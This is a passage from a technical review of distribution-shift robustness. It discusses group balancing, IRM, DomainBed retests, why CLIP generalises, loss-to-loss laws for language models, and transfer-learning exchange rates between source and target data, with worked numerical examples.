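Discarding 97% of the data helps because the spurious feature no longer predicts the label when the groups are equally large, so using it doesn't help the network fit the data. Weighting keeps more data. In the earlier example with 900 common and 100 rare cases, it gives an effective 360 examples, while balancing would leave 200. But a flexible network can use the spurious feature for the common cases and memorise the rare ones, and weights do little to prevent this. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a kind of linear classifier when the data contain enough extreme values.

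Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much group labels helped in choosing settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy on the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 points for group DRO. With group labels available for selection, group DRO's advantage over ordinary training was 7 points. So a developer who can afford only a few group labels should probably use them in the validation set first.

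### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* repeated the DomainBed exercise for tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It trained 7,402 networks, many of them built on pretrained ones, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. The table shows three of the tasks. Its last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on labelled data from the deployment domain.

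| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on deployment domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound, motion) | 63.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Some of these gains are more than "marginal". MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, beat ordinary training in all ten of the main comparisons with several training domains. Its lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points and averaged 3.5 (calculated from the paper's results). The ten comparisons are not independent, since eight of them reuse two datasets with different combinations of inputs, and singling out MOOSA after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favor. Still, one method winning every time is better evidence than a different method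 winning each time. MBCD did well on kitchen actions but came last on motor faults, so a paper that tested it only on kitchen actions would have been misleading.

Specialised algorithms improve accuracy less on the old collections when the pretrained network is larger. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 85.7% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 96.7% for a simple linear classifier trained on the pooled domains, using features from a mid-sized version of CLIP. Giving the classifier a description of each image's domain usually helped, but the gain was marginal or levelled off for the largest networks. This may be partly because the web images used for pretraining already include cartoons and sketches.

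*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) argues that algorithms for new domains were highly effective when networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and that the benchmarks for these algorithms suit modern networks less well because those networks already do well on them without further training. DomainBed's results don't support the first claim. The second is more plausible, but a benchmark that has become easy is poor evidence about harder shifts, such as a new hospital or a reversed spurious feature.

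### Where a specialised algorithm wins

The strongest case for IRM comes from Colored MNIST, a dataset that contains exactly the failure IRM addresses. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the dataset's makers randomly flip 25% of the labels, then colour the digits so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A predictor that reads the digits perfectly is 75% accurate in every domain, while one that uses only colour averages 85% in the two training domains and gets 10% in the test domain.

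DomainBed's main selection rule therefore favors the wrong predictor. Under that rule, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy with each domain hidden in turn, and ordinary training averaged 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. They do not consider this a valid benchmark, because the hidden domain is supposed to be unavailable. But a developer with some labelled deployment cases could legitimately choose settings this way, and choosing among 20 candidates takes far fewer labels than training a network. In this case, IRM beat ordinary training only when labels from the hidden domain were used to choose settings, and the gain was 11.7 points.

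Group DRO also beat ordinary training on MultiNLI in both studies, by 11.3 and 10.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing does badly there because the spurious words are uncommon. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one, yet balancing the groups discards 96% of the data (calculated from their counts). Group DRO can correct the problem while learning from all the examples.

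Sometimes knowing what will shift makes a special algorithm unnecessary. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another set of coloured digits on which IRM did no better than ordinary training, even with the code from IRM's inventors. Training on grey versions of the images worked perfectly. But a spurious feature can't always be deleted so cleanly; a hospital's style, for example, can't be removed from an X-ray by dropping one column.

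### Stability and average accuracy

An algorithm that ignores unreliable features loses whatever they would have contributed, and this loss can be large. In the IRM example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the regression on both inputs has a mean squared error of 0.91 in its own domain, while the regression on $x_1$ alone has an error of 10. If $x_2$ is always zero in some new domain, perhaps because a sensor has failed, the first error rises to 18.3 and the second stays at 10 (calculated from the equations above). If every deployment domain is one of these two kinds, the regression on both inputs has the lower average error unless the sensor has failed in more than 52% of them. The regression on $x_1$ alone is still the better choice for someone who cares about the worst domain.

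Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data on bicycle rentals. They predicted hourly rentals from the weather, treating each season as a domain. One model used temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search had identified as the inputs with a stable relation to rentals. The researchers trained both models on one season at a time and tested them on the other three.

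| Mean squared error | All weather inputs | Stable inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Season used for training (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (highest minus lowest) | 105 | 35 |

The model with all the inputs was better on average even in the new seasons, but its errors varied three times as widely. The search for stable inputs also used data from all four seasons, so a developer with only one season of data could not have repeated it.

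The value of stability therefore depends on how far the new domains might differ from the old. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues randomly drew the strength of an unstable relation for each new domain from a distribution centred on its training value of 5. The unstable predictor did better on average than the stable one when the standard deviation of these draws was below about 3.1, but its worst error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

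## Training data as the source of robustness

Most of the few image classifiers with effective robustness (higher out-of-distribution accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts) were trained on larger and more varied datasets. Many researchers have concluded that robustness comes mainly from the training distribution, not from specialised algorithms. Testing this requires changing the data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. CLIP is the best-studied case.

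### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions. It has one network for images and one for text. Training makes the two networks' outputs similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy, half as much as most ImageNet classifiers lose.

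CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the training distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of sentences at test time, and the contrastive objective, which trains the model to produce similar outputs for matching images and captions and dissimilar outputs for mismatched ones.

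Earlier work was enough to rule out dataset size as the source of robustness, because it had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Testing the captions required images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered this text for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained models with the same image network either on the captions, using CLIP's objective, or on the class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on the 400 million captions,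 raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

This comparison could easily have missed a benefit of captions for sketches, because the best captions model was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained an image network on the same images with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of an image. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

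| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had no language network at all, yet its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

The last two proposed causes also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variations of the test sentences. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness.

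That left the training distribution. The evidence against the other causes is good, but CLIP's algorithm is still valuable, partly because it can use data that an ordinary classifier can't. Fang and colleagues point out that learning from captions removes the need for consistent class labels, which makes a diverse training set much easier to assemble. Even the SimCLR model needed captions to get its labels.

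Crediting the training distribution with robustness doesn't identify which property of the data matters. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six public sources of captioned images and found that their performance varied substantially from one shift to another. A very large dataset seems not to be necessary. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained a standard ResNet-50 on 2.4 million images and reported robustness comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. Their result shows that a developer can achieve robustness with a few million well-chosen images and without CLIP's algorithm. Because the two models differ in their images, labels and objective, the comparison alone doesn't establish which difference made up for having less than a hundredth of the data.

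### A second reference test set

Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. Fang and colleagues used ImageNet for every model, although most CLIP models were not trained on it. A model trained on YFCC is at a disadvantage on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy understates how good it is. The line then predicts too low an accuracy under the shift, and the model appears robust when it exceeds that prediction.

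Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test set can change which models look more robust. They tested models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC on Recht and colleagues' new images. The YFCC models looked more robust over most of the range when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was held-out YFCC images. Both comparisons used the same models and the same accuracies on the new images.

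Shi and colleagues therefore predict out-of-distribution accuracy from two in-distribution accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each training source:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height above that plane. The next table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four shifted test sets. LAION is a large public collection of captioned web images.

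| Models | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC by Shi and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION by Shi and colleagues | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to these same models, among others, which pushes the average error towards zero. The OpenCLIP models, trained by other researchers, are a better test because they were not used in the fit. Most of their apparent robustness also disappeared, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

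These results mean that a model's accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and LAION together, not that CLIP is less accurate on sketches. But LAION contains drawings, so a test set held out from it probably does too. If so, accuracy on that test set partly measures the ability it is supposed to predict. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on such large collections.

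### Removing familiar images from the training data

Removing drawings from CLIP's training data can test whether it generalises to them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first examined individual training images that resembled the test images. They found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

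That correlation could have an innocent cause, since common kinds of sketch may also be easy ones. So they retrained CLIP without the similar images. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity between a test image $t$ and a training image $x$, as an existing CLIP model measures it. They removed a LAION image $x$ if, for some test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x').$$

Removing 8.3 million of about 201 million training images left none closer to a test sketch than the closest image in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to reach roughly 14%. The removed images therefore accounted for only about 15% of CLIP's advantage (calculated from these figures). The researchers concluded that something else about the data had taught CLIP features that generalise.

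A year later, several of the same researchers found a gap in this argument. The rule had removed close matches to the test images but left many other renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that such images still made up at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned training set, or more than 11 million images.

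This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was preserved, and used some of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the images. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong style. Then they trained the same CLIP model on four training sets of 57 million images each.

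| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them was less than half what it was with the random sample. The missing style is the likely cause, because accuracy on renditions recovered completely when only clear renditions were put back (third row). The many ambiguous images that the sorting also removed, which might have been useful for other reasons, were still left out. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions.

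On test sets of unusual photographs, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so style does not fully explain robustness to every shift.

### Whether coverage counts as robustness

Adding drawings to the training set makes a later shift to drawings smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make the learner better at handling a shift that remains. One can therefore object that broad data produces coverage rather than robustness, and that the tests designed for ImageNet models don't distinguish between the two.

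The objection is irrelevant to someone who wants to classify drawings. Adding drawings to the training data improves accuracy on them with little loss on natural images. In the table above, replacing 13 million photographs lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points.

The distinction matters for cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose two classifiers are both 80% accurate on drawings, but only one was trained on drawings. The one that wasn't has already worked on one unfamiliar style, which is some reason to expect it to work on another, such as embroidery. The other classifier's score is much weaker evidence, because it measures performance on a familiar style. For the same reason, a developer can't safely infer from CLIP's results on sketches that it will work on a new kind of medical scan.

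The two removal experiments together suggest that CLIP generalises in a limited way. The 2023 experiment removed the training images most like each test sketch. For a sketch of a dog, these would often be other sketches of dogs, while sketches of cats and photographs of dogs stayed in. Accuracy fell by about 5 points. When the 2024 experiment removed nearly all the sketches, accuracy fell by more than half. A natural explanation is that CLIP can recognise a familiar object in a style it has seen only on other objects, but has much more trouble with a style it has never seen. This hasn't been tested directly, because the 2023 experiment didn't remove every sketch of a dog.

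Training on photographs also helped models recognize renditions. The model trained only on natural images classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, far above chance. When the researchers added renditions to sets of photographs of different sizes, the models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Broad data can thus make examples from the deployment distribution more valuable, an effect that the term "coverage" doesn't describe.

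Both experiments used only CLIP's algorithm, so they show how much that algorithm depends on having drawings in the data. Another algorithm might learn more about drawings from photographs alone. It would have little value on ordinary web data, which already contains many drawings, but a lot of value on the natural-only set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their datasets partly so that researchers could look for such an algorithm.

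### Loss on one text and loss on another

Language models offer a chance to vary data and algorithm more systematically. A language model's loss on a text is low if it gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next, and the same model has different losses on different texts. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted these losses against each other for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For models trained on a corpus $p$, the losses on two datasets $x$ and $y$ followed a shifted power law:

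$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}.$$

$E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ are the lowest losses that training on $p$ could reach on the two datasets. Under the law, the avoidable part of one loss is a power of the avoidable part of the other. The researchers estimated $E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ from how each loss fell with training compute, then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ to between 200 and 800 checkpoints for each configuration.

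They then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the old curve.

| Ingredient | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Mainly two, with about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Small |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Very small |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
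| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

Llama and GPT are transformers, which compare each token with earlier ones, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of the text. Surprisingly, if a Llama and a Mamba model trained on the same corpus had equal loss on one dataset, they usually had similar losses on the others. But even removing duplicates from The Pile, a training corpus, slightly changed how loss on one dataset related to loss on another.

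*LLMs on the Line* also compares individual models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The first two columns below show average losses on five sets of test questions. The last two show averages without one of the five, MMLU, calculated from the losses on each set. Lower losses are better.

| Training corpus | Llama | Mamba | Llama, without MMLU | Mamba, without MMLU |
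|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.32 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.74 | 4.76 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 | 4.65 | 4.68 |

With all five sets, the choice of corpus changes the loss by up to almost 0.9, and the choice of architecture by at most 0.16. But MMLU alone accounts for 58% to 83% of FineWeb-Edu's lead over the other two corpora. MMLU consists of exam questions and FineWeb-Edu of web pages selected for their educational value, so this is probably another effect of coverage.

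Without MMLU, the contrast between data and architecture is much weaker. When both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba leads Llama by 0.17, about the same as the 0.16 that Llama gains from training on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4. The two FineWeb-Edu models had the same loss, 2.90, on held-out text from that corpus, so a difference in how well they had learned it can't explain Mamba's lead. A smaller pair of models shows nearly the same lead. Two pairs of models are little evidence against thousands of checkpoints, but they show that "very small" describes the overall pattern and may not hold for a particular task.

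### What the algorithm still determines

The curves compare models at equal loss, showing how a given loss on $x$ translates into a loss on $y$. The corpus largely determines this relationship. The algorithm still matters a great deal for how much compute a model needs to reach the given loss on $x$, which the curves don't measure. *LLMs on the Line* therefore advises developers to choose the corpus for performance on the tasks they care about and the architecture for efficiency.

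The slope of the curve shows how the two interact:

$$\frac{dL_y}{dL_x} = \kappa K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa - 1}.$$

If a better algorithm lowers the loss on $x$ slightly at the same compute, the loss on $y$ falls by that amount times the slope. As an invented example, let $\kappa = 1$, so that the curves are straight lines, and suppose two corpora give

$$\text{corpus 1: } L_y = 1.2\,(L_x - 2) + 2.6, \qquad \text{corpus 2: } L_y = 0.8\,(L_x - 2) + 3.4.$$

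An algorithm that lowers $L_x$ from 3.0 to 2.8 lowers $L_y$ by 0.24 with corpus 1 and by 0.16 with corpus 2, so the same improvement yields 50% more with corpus 1. At $L_x = 3.0$, $L_y$ is 0.4 lower with corpus 1. A developer who only has corpus 2 could still match that $L_y$, but only by finding an algorithm, or buying enough compute, to bring $L_x$ down to 2.5. So algorithms can matter a lot in deployment even if data "determines" the relation between the two losses.

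Equal loss is also a somewhat artificial condition, because changing the corpus usually changes the loss on $x$ as well. In the comparison above, the models trained on The Pile had a loss of 3.32 on FineWeb-Edu text after the same number of tokens, against 2.90 for those trained on FineWeb-Edu itself. (A better corpus can also act as a compute multiplier, by cutting the compute needed to reach a fixed performance.)

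The finding has other limits. The models the researchers trained themselves were tiny by current standards. They measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, and the law held even on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which one Mamba model never did better than guessing. The researchers left out runs with the Adam optimiser, which generally failed to converge. Some published Llama models did not fit the curve, perhaps because they use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. If that is the reason, a small change to the algorithm can matter. All the models learned by ordinary next-token prediction, and the paper cites a method that adds layers gradually during training and changes how well a given loss translates into accuracy.

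### Architectures compared on the same data

A recent study of pretrained models seems at first to give architecture a larger role. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for statistics of a model's weights that predict how much accuracy the model loses under a shift. Across 116 models of text, images, proteins and other data, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the accuracy loss. When they grouped the models and picked the best statistic for each group, the average correlation was 0.478 for grouping by training objective, 0.745 for grouping by architecture, and 0.824 for grouping by both.

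These figures don't measure how much architecture contributes to robustness, because nobody changed a model's architecture while keeping its data fixed, and the models in different groups faced different shifts. Picking a statistic separately for each small group also inflates the correlations. The finest groups have 5 to 16 models. With five models, a useless statistic has a 13% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, and the best of five such statistics, if independent, has about a 50% chance (our calculation). Bae and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance for three further families of models. The direction was right each time, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

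Mallak and Maalouf (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, which uses simulated driving. They trained networks on recordings of rural drives on dry summer days to turn a camera image into steering and throttle. They then changed up to three conditions: the scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The table gives average success in the changed conditions.

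| Driving network | Training recordings | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 14 | 36.9% |
| Convolutional | 14 | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer | 14 | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer | 5 | 52.4% |
| Vision transformer on DINO features | 14 | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer on CLIP features | 14 | 86.4% |
| Vision transformer on BLIP-2 features | 14 | 88.5% |

The convolutional network and the vision transformer were trained on the same recordings, and both succeeded on 100% of drives in the training conditions. In the changed conditions, their success rates differed by 17 percentage points. The choice of algorithm clearly mattered, which a test on the training distribution alone would not have shown. The two networks may not have been equally good even in the training conditions, since both could complete every drive and still differ in how well they drove. In driving, unlike in classifying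 photographs, each steering error also changes what the camera records next, which could turn a small weakness into a crash.

More data from the same source helped less than the better architecture. Going from 5 recordings to 14 added 4.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points, but they compared a 5-recording model trained in spring with a 14-recording model trained in summer, so their figure reflects a change in the source of the data as well as the amount.

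The largest gain, of 27 to 31 points, came from replacing the raw image with features from large pretrained networks. For a company that downloads CLIP and adds its own recordings, this is a gain from the algorithm, since the pretrained weights are part of the algorithm. For whoever trained CLIP, Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from the training images. Those images almost certainly include city streets, snow and night scenes, so coverage may explain much of the gain here too. Pretraining the same network on a collection without such scenes would test this.

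The driving study included one small test of whether training data can help in conditions the data don't include. Adding night drives in the countryside to the BLIP-2 model's training data raised its success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%. But each figure comes from only 100 simulated drives, and success in the city in the rain fell by 2 points with cars and by 4 with animals.

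## What data from another domain is worth

The number of examples is a fair measure of how much data a learner has only when they all come from the deployment distribution. Ten thousand X-rays from another hospital might be as useful to a clinic as ten thousand of its own, or as a hundred, or they might make its predictor worse. Researchers call the domain that supplies the extra examples the source and the deployment domain the target.

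### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, asked what error the best possible algorithm can guarantee with $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ labelled target examples. The answer depends on how well success in the source carries over. Let $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ be the excess error of a predictor in the source, meaning its error minus the lowest error in its class, and let $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ be the same for the target. A number $\rho$ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant $C$ and every $h$ in the class,

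$$C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_Q(h)^{\rho}.$$

With $C = 1$, a predictor within 1 percentage point of the best in the source could be up to 10 points from the best in the target if $\rho = 2$, but at most 1 point if $\rho = 1$.

Ignoring constants and the complexity of the class, $n_P$ source examples are then worth

$$n_P^{(2-\beta_Q)/((2-\beta_P)\rho)}$$

target examples. Each $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the labels in that domain are less noisy. If both domains are equally noisy, the formula reduces to $n_P^{1/\rho}$, the form in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020). At $\rho = 2$, 10,000 source examples count as about 100 target examples, and a million count as about 1,000. (The complexity $d$ of the class can matter a lot. Keeping it gives $d\,(n_P/d)^{1/\rho}$, so with $d = 100$ the same 10,000 would count as about 1,000.)

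An invented example shows how an exponent of 2 could arise. Suppose people have a disease whenever a blood value exceeds some unknown threshold, and let $t$, between 0 and 1, be how far a sick patient's value lies above it. At the screening clinic that will use the test, all values of $t$ are equally common. The training data come from a specialist hospital, where most patients are very ill and the density of $t$ is $2t$, so borderline cases are rare. The learner sets its cut-off at the lowest value among the sick patients in the training data. A cut-off that is too high by $t$ misses a share $t$ of the clinic's sick patients but only $t^2$ of the hospital's.

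The average miss rate at the clinic is $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ sick patients from the clinic, and about $0.886/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ from the hospital. So 10,000 sick patients from the hospital give a miss rate of 0.89%, the same as 112 from the clinic.

| Average miss rate wanted at the clinic | Clinic patients needed | Hospital patients needed | Hospital patients per clinic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 78 | 9 |
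| 1% | 99 | 7,850 | 79 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 785,000 | 786 |

The exchange rate therefore gets worse as the required miss rate falls. If a hospital record costs a fiftieth as much as a clinic record, hospital records are the cheaper way to reach a 10% miss rate, but clinic records are cheaper for reaching 1%. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that comes close to the lowest possible cost without knowing the exponent. It collects larger and larger batches from both domains and stops once either dataset passes an accuracy test. It needs many unlabelled inputs from the target domain, and they present it as a theoretical result rather than a tool.

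If the roles are reversed, so that the clinic supplies the data and the hospital uses the test, a hundred clinic patients are worth about 5,150 of the hospital's own, because the clinic sees far more of the borderline cases needed to locate the threshold. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. It can also happen when the source has cleaner labels, as when laboratory data is used to train a predictor for the field. A distance between domains that is the same in both directions can't capture these effects.

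They were also surprised to find that combining the two samples gains little over using the more useful one alone. The effective total is roughly the number of target examples plus the number of target examples the source data is worth. If 10,000 source examples are worth 100 target examples and the developer has 500 target examples, discarding the source data leaves 500 out of 600. Discarding the less useful sample never loses more than half the total. But the developer usually doesn't know which sample is less useful, and choosing by accuracy on held-out target examples can give a much worse guarantee. Their algorithm instead takes the predictor with the lowest source error among those whose target error is close to the lowest.

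The theory mostly assumes that the same predictor is best in both domains. If concept shift makes the best source predictor perform poorly in the target, no finite $\rho$ exists, and more source data can only bring the learner closer to that poor predictor.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured an exchange rate for language models. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on 24 billion characters of text. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same loss on Python. With $D_F$ characters of Python for fine-tuning and $N$ parameters, their results fitted

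$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the first row gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. (Hernandez and colleagues' chart shows a multiple of roughly 1,000 for this case, so the law can be off by a factor of two for a single model.) With ten times as much Python, or 3 million characters, $D_T$ rises by about 50% to about 215 million characters, but that is only 72 times the fine-tuning data.

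Under this law, unlike in Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula, source data is worth more when there is more target data. It is also worth more when the model is larger. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10 raises $D_T$ about as much as multiplying the amount of Python by 100. Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other languages raises $D_T$ elevenfold if the developer has one character of Python, and slightly less than fourfold if the developer has 300,000.

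The law holds only when target data are scarce. With over 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a state that is hard to change. But they tested only Python as a target and did little to tune the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might remove the effect.

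*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers to predict the loss directly. With $f$ fine-tuning examples, and $p$ equal to the number of pretraining tokens plus one, its law is

$$L(p,f) = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where the exponents are not the same quantities as in the earlier law. A model without pretraining has $p = 1$. Setting the two losses equal shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

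$$\left(\frac{G + A}{G + A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

(The paper prints a different solution, in which more pretraining would lower the effective data. This looks like an algebra mistake.) Pretraining multiplies the effective data by the same factor whether someone has 100 fine-tuning examples or 100,000. More pretraining raises this factor, but only towards a ceiling, which is 16 for the invented values $G = 1$, $A = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

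The two laws therefore differ on whether the multiplier falls as target data accumulate. This matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more target data. A developer can test it at low cost by fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing target data and measuring how much performance changes, as Hernandez and colleagues suggest.

### When more data hurts

In both laws, source data have some positive worth for a learner with few target examples. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that the same kind of source data can help in small amounts and harm in large ones. Their simplest case has two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line, and a classifier that puts its cut-off halfway between the two class averages. The source data look the same but lie $\Delta$ further to the right. If the learner pools $n$ target and $m$ source examples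 without knowing which is which, the expected squared error of the cut-off is approximately

$$\left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread within each class. The first term is the bias from the shifted examples, which starts at zero and grows as more of them are added. The second term comes from chance and shrinks with more examples of either kind. The values in the next table are calculated from their formulas, using their settings of $n = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\Delta = 1.6$, with class averages 10 apart.

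| Source examples added | Squared error of the cut-off | Classification error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 28 | 0.90 | 30.93% |
| 300 | 1.69 | 31.00% |

The effect on classification is tiny here, so this case shows only that the pattern can occur. The benefit also shrinks as target data grow. With 1,000 target examples, adding the best number of source examples lowers the squared error of the cut-off by 1% instead of 10%.

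Neural networks showed the pattern more strongly. De Silva and colleagues trained one to tell birds from cats, using a small set of upright pictures and varying numbers of rotated ones. Slightly rotated pictures helped however many were added. With pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the network did worse when there were 20 rotated pictures for every upright one than when there were fewer. Adding sketches to a small set of photographs had a similar effect. When the target was CIFAR-10, adding more ImageNet pictures kept helping, though less than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have.

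Data augmentation, pretraining and tuning didn't prevent source data from doing harm, but knowing which examples came from the source domain did. The learner can then minimise a weighted sum of its average losses on target and source examples. With the best weight, source data never did harm in the tests, though choosing the weight requires held-out target examples. So whether source data have negative worth depends on the algorithm, and an algorithm that uses each example's domain can be valuable just because it makes source data safe to include.

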